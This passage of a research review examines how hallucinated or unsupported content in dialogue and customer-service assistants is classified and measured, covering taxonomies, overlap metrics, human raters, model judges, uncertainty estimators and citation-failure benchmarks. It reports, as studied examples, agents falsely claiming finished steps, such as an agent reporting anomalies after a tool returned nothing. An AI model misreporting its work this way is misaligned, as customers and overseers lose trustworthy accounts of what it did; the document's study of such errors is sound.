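Dziri and colleagues would label the reply not attributable, because BEGIN's labels do not depend on whether a reply is true in the real world. *K-FinHallu* (2026), a benchmark of conversations about Korean finance, likewise counts general knowledge as an error, called "unverifiable", unless the retrieved passages support it. *The Map of Misbelief* extends this rule to true statements that contradict the source, such as the real year of Google's founding when the context gives a different one.

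The strict rule has practical advantages. A checker can apply it without deciding whether a statement is true, and the shop can trace every statement to a record it controls. A statement that is true in general can also be false for a particular customer. The right to cancel might not apply to a business that buys 20 laptops, and a model that recalls this right from its training may not recall the exception.

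On the other side, Ji and colleagues accept that such additions can be informative. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and allows that dialogue may need them in order to be engaging, provided they introduce no false facts. Liu and colleagues, who count only false claims, are on this side too.

The best argument for leniency is probably that the strict rule, applied alone, rewards an assistant for telling the customer nothing. The reply "Sorry, I'm not sure about that" passes because it contains no unsupported claim, even when the refund terms are in the record. *K-FinHallu* addresses this by adding two more errors. A "false refusal" is a refusal to answer when the passages contain enough evidence, and a "false acceptance" is an answer when they don't.

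Much of the disagreement comes from the tasks each side has in mind. Someone who reads a summary wants to know what the document contains, so a true fact from elsewhere misrepresents it, whereas small talk depends on such facts. A shop needs both rules for its assistant. A remark that fingerprints show up more on a black laptop matters little, but if the assistant mentions a legal right to cancel, the customer may keep the laptop past the 14th day because of it. For prices, options, deadlines and rights, the strict rule seems clearly better, since the shop may have to honour what the assistant writes.

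How the assistant words a claim also matters. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points out that these classifications compare a text with a reference and leave out its effect on the reader. "It may also come in blue, but please check" and "It comes in blue" can get the same label, although a customer is much more likely to order after reading the second.

### Options that are not in the database

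A task-oriented system helps the user with a task such as a booking or a return, and usually draws on a database. In older designs, one module chose the facts to convey and another put them into words. In an example from the survey, the second module receives the name of the Pickwick Hotel and the price range "moderate". Writing that the hotel is in a high price range would be an intrinsic error, and adding that it is in San Diego would be an extrinsic one.

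Because the input is a list of slots (the fields that the reply should convey), researchers can count the errors directly. If $N$ is the number of slots in the input, $p$ the number that the reply leaves out and $q$ the number that it adds, then

$$\text{slot error rate} = \frac{p + q}{N}$$

Suppose the input has four slots: the laptop's name, silver, black and the 14-day return period. The reply "The Tarn 14 comes in silver and blue, and you have 14 days to return it" leaves out black and adds blue, so its slot error rate is 2/4, or 50%. The measure weights omissions and inventions equally, although only inventions are unsupported content.

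Whether an addition is a contradiction or merely unverifiable also depends on whether the database is complete. If silver and black are the only colours, "blue" contradicts the database. Liu and colleagues take this view in their example of an agent that has to press "Submit" on a payment page with only the buttons "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". They treat the page's code as a full list of its buttons, so the claim that a Submit button exists is false. Ji and colleagues, by contrast, call it extrinsic when a system recommends a Hong Kong hotel missing from its database. A shop could reasonably treat its colour list as complete and its notes on refunds as incomplete, but it would have to tell the checker so.

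Hudeček and Dušek (2023), in *Are Large Language Models All You Need for Task-Oriented Dialogue?*, tested five models on tasks such as booking and read about 20 failed dialogues from each. In 10–20% of these failed dialogues, or only two to four per model, the model's replies had no basis in the context, for example because they offered something that wasn't in the database.

*Diving Deep into Modes of Fact Hallucinations in Dialogue Systems* (Das, Saha and Srihari, 2023) gives the most detailed classification of wrong entities. It uses a knowledge graph, which stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Tarn 14 – comes in – silver". Suppose the shop's graph also records that the laptop's maker is Halden and that its sleeve, sold separately, is green. The table below uses these facts to illustrate the eight types, and its last column gives the lowest and highest percentages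 that Das and colleagues found across four ways of picking the next token.

| Type | What the reply does | Example | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic-soft | Brings in something close to the right answer | "It comes in grey" | 8.8–15.5% |
| Extrinsic-hard | Brings in something unlike the right answer | "It comes in walnut" | 3.5–9.8% |
| Extrinsic-grouped | Brings in something of a preset type, here cities | "It comes in Berlin" | 0.4–1.6% |
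| Intrinsic-soft | Misuses a similar item from the graph | "It comes in green" | 0.3–1.4% |
| Intrinsic-hard | Misuses an unrelated item from the graph | "It comes in Halden" | 0.2–2.0% |
| Intrinsic-repetitive | Misuses an item that has already come up | "It comes in green", after a question about the sleeve | 0.2–4.0% |
| History-corrupted, extrinsic | Builds on an earlier invention | "The blue one has the same return period" | 1.1–3.3% |
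| History-corrupted, intrinsic | Builds on an earlier misuse of the graph | "The green one has the same return period" | 0.5–3.3% |

"Intrinsic" has yet another meaning in this table. It refers to misusing something in the graph, and "it comes in green" needn't contradict any entry.

The replies came from GPT-2, a small early language model, after training on chats about films, music, sport and books. Das and colleagues collected 200 replies for each of four methods of picking tokens. They don't explain how 200 replies can produce a figure such as 10.91%, so the decimals mean little. The order is clearer, with extrinsic-soft errors the most common under all four methods. A shop should worry about these most, because a customer would notice that "Berlin" isn't a laptop colour but would have no reason to doubt "grey".

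### The customer-service scheme of 2025

Schemes for customer service include errors that have little to do with invention. Gao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue*, had experts label real sessions from an online platform and sorted 1,000 examples of hallucination into four types:

- Factual hallucination (481 examples) is a claim that departs from the facts or from real business information, such as the blue laptop.
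- Misuse of retrieved results (321) happens when the system finds relevant text but applies it wrongly. The assistant might look up the refund terms, find a tablet's 30-day period next to the laptop's, and give the customer 30 days.
- Relevance hallucination (144) is an answer that sounds right for the business but misses what the customer needs. Asked about refunds, the assistant might explain how to pay in instalments.
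- Logical inconsistency (54) is reasoning that seems coherent but conflicts with how the business works, for example that the customer must wait until day 14 because the return period lasts 14 days.

The counts describe the benchmark's make-up and are not error rates. Gao and colleagues also keep a separate set of 1,000 business risks, 138 of which concern "overcommitting", or promising more than the platform can guarantee. "You will have your money tomorrow" could go in either set because it is both a promise and a claim about refund times that the record doesn't support.

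The relevance type departs most from the older definitions, because everything the assistant writes about instalments may be true and in the record. The court and customer-service studies of 2020 and 2021 gave such a reply a lower relevance score, whereas here it counts as a hallucination. *K-FinHallu* has a similar type, and so, in effect, does *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025). Of its 251 hallucinated replies from real chats of 2023, 157 conflicted with facts, 85 with the user's input and 9 with the context. In its example of an input conflict, a user asks how to make a drug and the model describes what the drug is. Up to about a third of the hallucinations in that collection could therefore be answers to the wrong question.

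### When the procedure is wrong

*DIALFORK* (Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello et al., 2026) extends the word "hallucination" to conversations in which every statement may be correct. The intended procedure has four components: a set of states $\mathcal{S}$ (the steps of the conversation), a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$ that the agent can take, a rule $\delta$ that picks the next state from the current one and the user's message, and an objective $\mathcal{O}$. An agent commits a procedural hallucination when it departs from this procedure. For example, if a shop's assistant must ask for the order number and check the delivery date before sending a refund, skipping the date check would be a procedural hallucination.

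| Type | What changes | Example, after "I'd like to return my Tarn 14" |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow identity corruption | $\mathcal{S}$, $\mathcal{A}$ and $\delta$: the agent follows the procedure for another task | "Let's find you a laptop! What is your budget?" |
| Step selection policy corruption | $\delta$: the agent skips, repeats or reorders steps | "Your refund is on its way!" |
| Goal replacement | $\mathcal{O}$: the agent pursues a different goal | "First, how would you rate our website?" |
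| Conflicting system constraints | $\mathcal{O}$, in part: an extra rule keeps interrupting the task | "Just to confirm, you want to return a Tarn 14?" |

To produce test cases, Burdisso and colleagues had a language model play both the customer and an agent that followed the procedure, which gave them 2,134 sound conversations. They then reran each one 16 times from its original random seed, each time inserting, at one of four points, an instruction to commit one of the four errors. Including the originals, this gave them 36,278 conversations.

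Thirty people checked a sample of the conversations. For the first three types in the table, they rated how well each conversation followed the procedure. Sound conversations scored 94 out of 100, compared with 58 when the error began at the latest point and 14 when it began at the earliest, so the benchmark's construction seems to work. But the agent was told to make these errors, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often real assistants make them.

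One test used similarity measures to rank the four altered versions of a conversation by how early they went wrong. The score was Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for chance. Comparing whole conversations by meaning scored 0.52 to 0.75, depending on the software that turned text into numbers. FlowScore, a new measure that matches conversations turn by turn, scored 0.81 to 0.85. Burdisso and colleagues conclude that similarity of procedure is distinct from similarity of meaning. This seems too strong, since FlowScore also compares the meanings of turns and, as they acknowledge, doesn't yet account for the order of the turns.

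Another test was to find the turn where a conversation first went wrong. Simple detectors that had learned which kinds of turn usually follow each other were off by about two turns on average. They flagged 93–95% of the altered conversations, but also 12–16% of the sound ones.

Liu and colleagues reserve the word "hallucination" for false beliefs about the world, so they would not call most of these errors hallucinations. They call it a planning error when an agent acts badly on correct beliefs, and an instruction-following error when it ignores its goal. The examples in the table support a similar distinction. "Your refund is on its way!" is false because nobody has sent a refund, whereas an unnecessary request for confirmation is annoying but gives the customer no false information. It seems more useful to count false reports of finished steps as unsupported content and to treat the rest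 as failures to follow the procedure.

False reports of this kind also occur when nobody has asked for them. In *Beyond Final Answers*, Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026) examined 225 runs in which AI agents carried out industrial maintenance tasks. In one run, a tool meant to detect anomalies in a chiller's water flow returned nothing, but the final reply still reported anomalies. Badave and colleagues label this error both procedural and factual.

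### What a checker has to read

A checker can reliably find an error only if it has the text that the error conflicts with. It needs the record and the reply to find either a contradiction or an addition. Telling the two apart may still help the shop, since a contradiction suggests that the model misread an entry, while an addition may mean that an entry is missing. The checker needs evidence from outside the record to separate true additions from false ones. It needs the customer's message to catch an answer to the wrong question, and the previous turns to catch a reply that builds on an earlier invention. The soft and hard types of Das and colleagues require comparison with the right answer, which a checker in use doesn't have, so they are mainly useful for building test data.

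Detecting skipped steps requires access to the procedure itself. Burdisso and colleagues asked five language models to find the first incorrect turn in a finished conversation. Given only the conversation, the models were off by 4.5 to 6.5 turns on average. Given the procedure as well, they were off by 1.8 to 2.6 turns, but all five wrongly flagged more of the error-free conversations (17–82%, up from 10–30%).

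Errors that take more context to check are not always harder to detect. Badave and colleagues order their error types by how much a checker must read. A factual error can show up in a single step, a reference to an earlier result that never existed requires the history, and a procedural error requires the prescribed workflow. Yet the language model they used as a judge found 78 of the 95 runs that people had labelled procedural and 50 of the 65 labelled factual, but only 4 of the 21 with faulty logic and 3 of the 17 with references to nonexistent results. The judge's prompt included the expected answer, which may have revealed many of the skipped steps. The prompt had no separate place for tool results, and without them a judge would struggle to notice that an agent was citing a result it had never received.

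## Checking each claim against the source

Even a checker that has the right source needs a way to compare it with what the reply asserts. It can split the reply into claims and test each one against the source, though this takes more work than the most common quality measures and introduces errors of its own. Those measures can improve while unsupported claims become more common, because overlap scores compare the reply with another reply rather than the source, and overall ratings record only how good the reply seemed to a reader.

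### Overlap with a reference reply

Like BLEU, ROUGE compares a reply with a reference, usually what a person wrote at the same point in the conversation. A common version, ROUGE-L, looks for the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the series has $L$ words, the reply $m$ and the reference $n$, then in its simplest form

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m + n}$$

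A conversation about films from *RHO (ρ)*, by Ji, Liu and colleagues (2022), shows how this can go wrong. The team overlaps with the one that wrote the hallucination survey. A user asks where else they might know Judy Davis from, and the model receives one fact, that she starred in *The Ref*. The reference is a human reply that she also starred in *The Ref* and *My Brilliant Career*. Ignoring capitals and punctuation, the scores of two models' replies are as follows.

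| Reply | Words | Words in shared series | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She starred in The Referendum and The Golden Compass." | 9 | 5 | 0.53 |
| "Judy Davis also starred in The Ref. Have you seen this movie?" | 12 | 5 | 0.45 |

The first reply says Davis was in two films that the source doesn't connect with her, yet it gets the higher score because its sentence is structured like the reference. The second is fully supported but scores lower because it adds a follow-up question.

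The reference itself goes beyond the supplied fact, since the source doesn't mention *My Brilliant Career*. This is common in the dataset, a collection of chats about films, books, music and sport. Dziri, Madotto and colleagues (2021) found in *Neural Path Hunter* that 54.8% of the dataset's human replies name something that neither the conversation nor the nearby facts support. A model that learns to add a second film will sometimes get a better overlap score for doing so.

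In the RHO study, Ji and colleagues added a step that picks the candidate reply that best fits the supplied facts. An automatic measure of support rose from 46.0 to 48.0, while BLEU fell from 20.6 to 19.1. They attribute the fall to reference replies that diverge from the source. Human raters judged 81.7% of replies to be supported, up from 80.7%, so the step may not have helped much, but the lower BLEU score is not a good reason to reject it.

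### What raters miss in confident text

People can notice things that word counts don't measure, and developers often rely on a single human score for overall quality. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested what such a score captures. One group of crowdworkers rated 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, most of them written by language models. They scored each text from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important. A different group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error. Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals to answer lowered it most, while factual errors and misstatements of the request lowered it by much less.

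The people who mark errors also miss some kinds of them. In a second experiment, five models received hidden instructions to write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively and persuasively. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the three authors checked a smaller sample themselves. The table gives the percentage of texts with each error, excluding refusals.

| Style | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, authors | Request misstated, crowd | Request misstated, authors |
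|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Crowd annotators found the fewest factual errors in the assertive texts, where the authors found the most. The crowd annotators reported errors at more than half the authors' rate in cautious texts, but at less than a tenth of it in assertive ones.

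The reported percentages fit samples of 48, 59 and 57 texts. At those sizes, 12.5% and 24.6% correspond to 6 and 14 errors, a difference that could be due to chance. The authors also knew what they were testing, which may have biased the results. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is much too wide to be due to chance, and it would take a lot of bias to produce it.

Lack of time probably explains part of it. Crowdworkers were instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they were paid 60 pence for each pair of texts, and the median worker earned over £13 an hour. At that rate, the median worker spent less than three minutes checking two texts for seven kinds of error.

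Neither kind of error in the table quite matches unsupported content. "Factual" covers claims that are wrong about the world, whatever the request contained, and "request misstated" covers contradictions of the supplied text but not additions to it. Raters probably do no better at catching additions, because a plausible extra detail doesn't contradict anything in the text.

### From a reply to a rate

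Checking each claim separately makes it harder to overlook a detail just because the text around it reads well. In the Arden kettle example, the shop's record gives a capacity of 1.7 litres, two colours (black and white) and a 30-day return period. Suppose the model replies: "Happy to help! The Arden comes in black, white and red. It holds 1.7 litres, and you can return it within 30 days."

The first step is to split the reply into claims that make sense by themselves. "It holds 1.7 litres" has to become "The Arden kettle holds 1.7 litres", or nobody could check it alone. There are five claims here: three about colours, one about capacity and one about returns. For long answers a language model can do the splitting, as in one of the tests in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*

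Next the checker drops any text that needs no support, in this case "Happy to help!", and looks for evidence for each remaining claim. This is easy with a record of three entries, but a long policy document requires a search for the relevant passages. If the search misses the right one, a supported claim will look unsupported.

The fourth step is the entailment test. A person, a trained classifier or a language model decides whether the evidence guarantees the claim. Four of the claims pass, and "The Arden kettle comes in red" fails.

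The last step turns the verdicts into a number. With $n$ claims, let $s_i$ be 1 if the source entails claim $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\text{share of supported claims} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i = \frac{1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1}{5} = 80\%$$

The same reply gives quite different rates of unsupported content depending on the unit:

| Unit | Number checked | Number with unsupported content | Rate |
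|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| Sentence that makes a claim | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Reply | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Small choices in counting change these figures further. If the greeting counts as a sentence, the middle rate falls to 33%. If the splitter treats "comes in black, white and red" as a single claim, there are only three claims, and the first rate rises to 33%. A model with a rate of 20% per claim in one paper isn't necessarily better than a model with 50% per reply in another.

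An evaluator scoring several replies must also choose how to combine the results. Suppose a second reply makes one claim, and the record supports it. Pooling all the claims gives 1 unsupported claim in 6, or 17%. Averaging the two replies' rates, 20% and 0%, gives 10%. Pooling gives more weight to replies with many claims.

A reply with no claims at all, such as "Sorry, I'm not sure about that", has no rate, because the formula would divide by zero. The long-answer test in the uncertainty study, LongWiki, also rewards the amount of supported information, so an evasive answer scores badly. If $S$ claims out of $n$ have support, and a good answer should contain about $K$ of them, then

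$$P = \frac{S}{n}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

For the kettle reply, a quota of $K = 4$ seems about right, which gives a $P$ of 0.8, an $R$ of 1 and a score of 0.89. A model that replied only "It comes in black" would have a $P$ of 1 but an $R$ of 0.25, and would score 0.40. LongWiki sets $K$ at 32, which suits encyclopedic answers. The kettle reply would score only 0.22 with that quota, so a shop would need to choose its own quota. The score also gives a mistake about the colour the same weight as a mistake about the return period, although the two may not harm the customer equally.

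### Asking people about support

Human evaluations of support don't always check each claim, but the better ones judge support separately from other qualities. In the Neural Path Hunter study, Dziri and colleagues showed workers a conversation, a reply and the relevant facts from a knowledge graph. The workers answered four main questions: whether the reply was hallucinated with respect to the facts; if not, whether it was faithful or merely generic; whether it was coherent with the conversation, even if hallucinated; and whether it was grammatical. Three workers who had passed a test judged each reply, and the study used the majority judgment.

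GPT-2 generated the replies, 300 with each of five methods of picking the next token. The share of hallucinated replies rose from 21.3% when the software always took the most probable token to 40.3% when it drew at random from the 20 most probable. The share of coherent replies hardly changed (81.7% and 80.3%), and the share of grammatical ones rose slightly, from 95.7% to 97.3%. Judged only on coherence and grammar, the two methods would have seemed about equally good.

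At least 18% of the replies in the second group were hallucinated but also coherent and grammatical. The shares of replies with each property add up to 218%, and they could add up to at most 200% if no reply had all three. Most replies with all three properties would presumably have passed under the 0/1/2 rubric of the court study.

For RHO, Ji and colleagues asked workers whether each reply was faithful or hallucinated, and compared fluency separately by showing two systems' replies side by side. They did not ask about coherence, although a reply can be supported by the source and still be strange in a conversation. In one chat about a biography of Theodore Roosevelt, for example, the model generated the statement that the book "has genre Autobiography", which repeats a supplied fact almost word for word. Ji and colleagues found such replies when they read through the model's failures.

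Asking annotators separate questions doesn't guarantee that they will judge each one independently. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a text that a model had written for a different request. The mismatch made the text irrelevant but no less accurate, yet the workers marked more factual errors in it. They may have formed a bad impression first and then found errors to match. Conversely, people who had just checked a text for specific errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely. This seems a good reason to ask about support first, as the Neural Path Hunter study did.

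### Early automatic checkers and copied words

Human checks are expensive, so researchers have long wanted software to do them. Dziri and colleagues used their BEGIN benchmark to test eight automatic metrics dating from 2022 or earlier. Some, including BLEU and ROUGE, here compared the reply with the source document rather than with a reference reply. Others used neural networks to compare meanings. One, Q², generated questions about the reply and tried to answer them from the document. The rest were entailment classifiers, which sorted each reply into BEGIN's three classes: fully attributable, not attributable and generic.

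Such a classifier is usually scored by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of its flags that are right, and recall is the share of true cases it finds, so F1 is high only if both are. The best classifier in BEGIN reached an F1 of 46%, averaged over the three classes. A program that labelled everything "not attributable" would get 27%. The human annotators' labels had a precision of 96% against the majority verdict, though each annotator's own vote counted towards that verdict.

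Some of the lower scores are a little unfair. Standard entailment classifiers label whether the source entails a statement, contradicts it, or does neither. BEGIN mapped "neither" to "generic". The source neither entails nor contradicts the claim that the kettle comes in red, so a classifier that labeled it correctly would still get the BEGIN label wrong. This probably hurt the classifiers with standard training, which scored about 35%, but not the best one, which was trained on 8,000 examples made for BEGIN's own classes.

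A more serious problem was that copying raised the metrics' scores. Dziri and colleagues sorted the replies by how much of their wording was copied from the document. For every overlap and similarity metric, and for Q², unsupported replies that copied heavily scored higher on average than supported replies in different words. With the kettle's record, "customers can return it within 60 days" would tend to score better than "you have about a month to send it back". The classifiers had a similar weakness. Q² performed best, since it still gave supported paraphrases clearly higher scores than unsupported ones.

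The analysis measures only copying, so it doesn't separate paraphrase from inference. An inferred reply, such as one saying that a full kettle fills six mugs, shares hardly any words with the record, and there is no reason to think these metrics would treat it better than a paraphrase. Reasoning is also hard for later judges to check. One missed most of the faulty logic in Badave and colleagues' maintenance runs.

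Small talk caused a different error. Generic replies such as "I don't know about that" got lower median scores than unsupported ones on the overlap and similarity metrics, because they don't resemble any document. A developer who chose between models on these scores would be favouring replies that make things up over replies that admit ignorance. Dropping generic sentences before the entailment test avoids the problem, provided the checker recognises them.

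The metrics also did worse on longer sources. Sources averaged 27 words in one of BEGIN's three collections, and 215 and 271 in the other two, where the metrics gave supported and unsupported replies almost the same scores. Even 271 words is short compared with a shop's full terms and conditions.

Results from this period can be hard to compare even when the metric has the same name. On FeQA, another metric based on generating and answering questions, the GPT-2 baseline scored 26.5 in the Neural Path Hunter study and 39.6 in Ji and colleagues' RHO study. That 13-point difference is larger than the 9-point gap between the best and worst systems in the RHO comparison.

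A checker's measured accuracy also depends on whether it flags words or whole replies. The Neural Path Hunter study included a detector that marks suspicious words in a reply. On 500 replies that people had annotated, it found 61% of the hallucinated text, and 83% of its flags were right. When it flagged whole replies, people agreed with 96% to 98% of the flags. Flagging a whole reply correctly is easier because one correctly marked name is enough.

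### Model judges

Researchers now often use a large language model to check each claim against the source, with a prompt that explains what to look for. How well this works depends heavily on what text the model is given.

Ren and colleagues gave six open models the 800 replies from their collection of real chats and asked which contained hallucinations. The models received the user's message and the reply, but no documents. The best model, Qwen-3-32B, found 65% of the hallucinated replies, and 63% of its flags were right, for an F1 of 64%. Flagging every reply would have given an F1 of 48%, because 31% of the replies were hallucinated. Mistral-7B scored lower still, at 38%. Combining several models' verdicts by vote didn't beat the best single model, apparently because the models tended to make the same mistakes.

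People also found the task hard. The average F1 between pairs of the three human annotators was 74%, and their kappa was 0.59. Qwen's percentages imply 162 correct flags, 94 false ones and 89 misses, which gives a kappa of 0.47 with the human labels, somewhat lower than the annotators' kappa. Without a source, the judge has to rely on what it already knows, so the task tests its knowledge at least as much as its ability to check support.

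Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) gave their judge far more source material in *EVA-Bench*, which evaluates voice agents that handle calls about flights, workplace IT and human resources in healthcare. The judge rates from 1 to 3 how faithful an agent was to its instructions, company policies, tool results and what the caller said. Agreement (kappa) between the judge and human linguists was 0.84, compared with 0.74 between two linguists. For pass-or-fail ratings, the figures were 0.86 and 0.73.

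The first pair of figures uses a weighted kappa, in which confusing a 1 with a 3 counts four times as much as confusing a 1 with a 2, so they aren't comparable with the 0.59 and 0.47 from the chat study. The pass-or-fail figures are more comparable, and they are much higher.

These agreement figures don't show that the judge is better than the linguists. Suppose two people mark 100 conversations as pass or fail and agree on 85. On each of the other 15, the judge must match one of them. If the judge gets 7 of the 85 wrong, it still matches 171 of the 200 human verdicts, or 85.5%, which is slightly more often than the two people match each other. Bogavelli and colleagues point out this effect themselves. The 95% intervals also overlap a good deal (0.73 to 0.92 for the judge on the three-point scale, 0.57 to 0.87 for the linguists).

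The judge also gives each conversation a single rating that covers both broken policies and invented facts, so it could agree with a linguist that a call fails without having found the same false claim. High agreement on these ratings is good evidence that the judge can rank or filter conversations, but weaker evidence that it could show a customer which sentence is wrong.

A judge model can rank replies well and still give the wrong hallucination rate. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, two different models each judged the claims in long answers. One flagged fewer answers as hallucinated, although both ranked the answers' quality similarly. A published rate may therefore partly reflect which judge the researchers chose.

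The effect of a judge's errors on a rate is easy to work out. Let $r$ be the true share of bad replies, $t$ the share of bad replies that the judge flags and $f$ the share of good replies that it flags by mistake. The measured rate is

$$m = r\,t + (1 - r)\,f$$

For Qwen in the chat study, $t$ is 0.645 and $f$ is 94 out of 549, or 0.171. If the judge had the same error rates on a system in which 5% of replies were bad, it would flag 19.5% of the replies, and about five in six of those flags would be false. The better a system gets, the more its measured rate $m$ depends on the judge's false alarms. The true rate is $r = (m - f)/(t - f)$, but finding $t$ and $f$ requires a sample of similar replies that people have labelled.

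When a checker works claim by claim, the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of claims in the reply. If the checker wrongly flags 5% of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent, a fully supported reply with five claims has a 23% chance of getting at least one flag.

### Uncertainty as a warning sign

Measuring the model's confidence in its reply takes fewer resources than checking the reply against the source. Some methods use the probabilities of the tokens in the reply. Others generate several replies to the same question and measure how far they agree in meaning, prompt the model to estimate how likely its answer is to be right, or examine its attention weights.

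None of this directly tests whether the source entails the claim. The record for the Tarn 14 laptop gives customers 14 days to return it, but many shops allow 30. A model that had learned the more common period might answer "30 days" ten times out of ten. The answers would agree and each would have a high probability, so measured uncertainty would be low, but the claim would still contradict the record.

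The 2026 uncertainty study compared 46 such methods on three small open models, Mistral-7B and two sizes of Llama 2. Its main score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen bad reply gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On short factual questions that the models had to answer from memory, every family of methods did better than chance. They did worst on RAGTruth, where the average for each family was much closer to 0.5. In that collection, human annotators had marked the parts of replies that the supplied documents contradicted or did not support.

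Some methods did work on some models. For Mistral-7B, two methods based on token probabilities scored between 0.64 and 0.75 on RAGTruth, even among replies of similar length. On both Llama models the same two methods were close to chance or below it. For the larger Llama model, simply counting the tokens in the reply scored 0.75 and beat all 46 methods, the best of which reached 0.69. (Longer replies contained unsupported content more often.)

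A method's success on one task also predicted little about its success on another. With the model held fixed, the methods' rankings on different tasks had a Kendall's tau of only 0.09 to 0.13, barely above chance. Larger and newer models may behave differently. But a shop that uses someone else's model usually can't see its attention weights and may not get its token probabilities, so it is left mainly with the methods that compare several replies. The best of those did reasonably well on short factual questions but less well at judging whether a document supports a reply, which is the task the shop would need them for.

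## How often current assistants invent law, policies and products

Researchers have used language models as judges to measure unsupported content in recent assistants' answers on law, medicine, customer service and telephone support. The published rates run from about 16% of replies to 97% of cited claims. The assistants differ, but much of this range comes from how unsupported content is counted in each test.

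### Answers that must cite a source

One of the hardest tests is a benchmark from February 2026 with 950 opening questions about legal cases, academic research, medical guidelines and programming. In the first three subjects, the assistant must support its factual statements with inline citations. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation contains three replies. To limit the cost, the developers ran only 100 conversations in each of the first three subjects and all 200 in programming.

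In law, research and medicine, software extracts the claims that cite something and randomly selects at most five from each reply, for a maximum of 1,500 claims per subject. A model judge then searches the web and opens the cited text, including PDFs. The claim fails if the judge finds that the cited work doesn't exist as described or doesn't support the claim. Admissions of uncertainty and claims whose sources the judge can't open don't count as failures.

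In programming, the judge reads the whole reply. The reply fails if it contains a software package that doesn't exist, a wrong installation step or a function used incorrectly.

The table gives the failure rates of some of the models in percent. "Reasoning" means the model works through intermediate steps before it replies.

| Model | Legal cases | Research | Medical guidelines | Programming | Average |
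|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3 | 96.9 | 95.3 | 71.0 | 85.1 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 55.7 | 88.6 | 88.1 | 74.6 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5 | 52.8 | 91.1 | 92.8 | 50.3 | 71.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 31.7 | 61.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
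| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

Without web search, the models cite from memory, and about three quarters or more of their cited claims in research and medicine fail. Search makes those rates much lower, about 30% for Claude Opus 4.5, the best configuration at publication.

The benefit of search is less clear in law. Search lowered Opus's rate from 44.8% to 33.0%, but GPT-5.2's rose from 33.5% to 35.6%, a difference small enough to be chance. The lowest legal rate was 25.7%, which GPT-5.2 reached without search at its highest reasoning setting. But more reasoning didn't help consistently. GPT-5.2 did worse at the medium setting than at the low one, and Opus stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at all three settings.

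All these models came out in the second half of 2025. OpenAI's average rate without reasoning or search fell from 71.8% for GPT-5 in August to 58.8% for GPT-5.2 in December, so the strongest models of late 2026 probably do better than those in the table.

The standard is also strict, because a claim fails if the source supports only part of it. In one case, a reply cited a 2006 book by the psychologist Carol Dweck for the advice that teachers should respond to a struggling student with guiding questions. The reply added sample questions for a physics class, such as whether the student could draw a diagram. The judge failed the claim because the book doesn't contain those questions, but the human annotators accepted it as a fair application of her ideas.

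The judge also sometimes accepted claims that the source didn't support. In one case, a reply attributed a broad rule about puns in trademarks to a US court opinion, and the judge accepted it, but a human annotator found that the opinion never states such a rule. On 100 legal claims, the annotator agreed with the judge 94 times about whether the reference was right and 86 times about whether it supported the claim. That much disagreement could shift a rate by several points, but it couldn't turn 84% into a low number.

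The test is lenient about uncited claims. The extraction step looks for claims that come with a citation, so an assistant could make ten claims about the law without citing anything, and none would affect its rate.

### Wrong references and misused ones

A cited claim can fail because the reference is wrong or because a real reference doesn't support it. For research questions, the benchmark has separate figures for these two failures. Its figure for unsupported claims includes most or all of the claims with wrong references, so the middle column below is the total failure rate minus the rate of wrong references. All figures are percentages of cited claims.

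| Model | Reference wrong | Reference right, claim unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1 | 47.2 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 6.4 | 46.2 | 52.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 45.4 | 84.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0 | 22.6 | 29.6 |

Web search eliminated most of the wrong references for both models. For GPT-5.2, the share of cited claims whose reference was real but didn't support them barely changed, from 47% without search to 46% with it. This slightly understates the improvement, because many more references were real with search. Among claims with a real reference, the share whose reference didn't support them fell from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2 and from 74% to 24% for Opus.

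Part of Opus's lead may come from the kind of source it cites. The developers observed that Claude cited encyclopedic pages more often, while GPT more often retrieved research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open directly from the links they found. A model that cites a paper after seeing only its title and a snippet will often get the details wrong.

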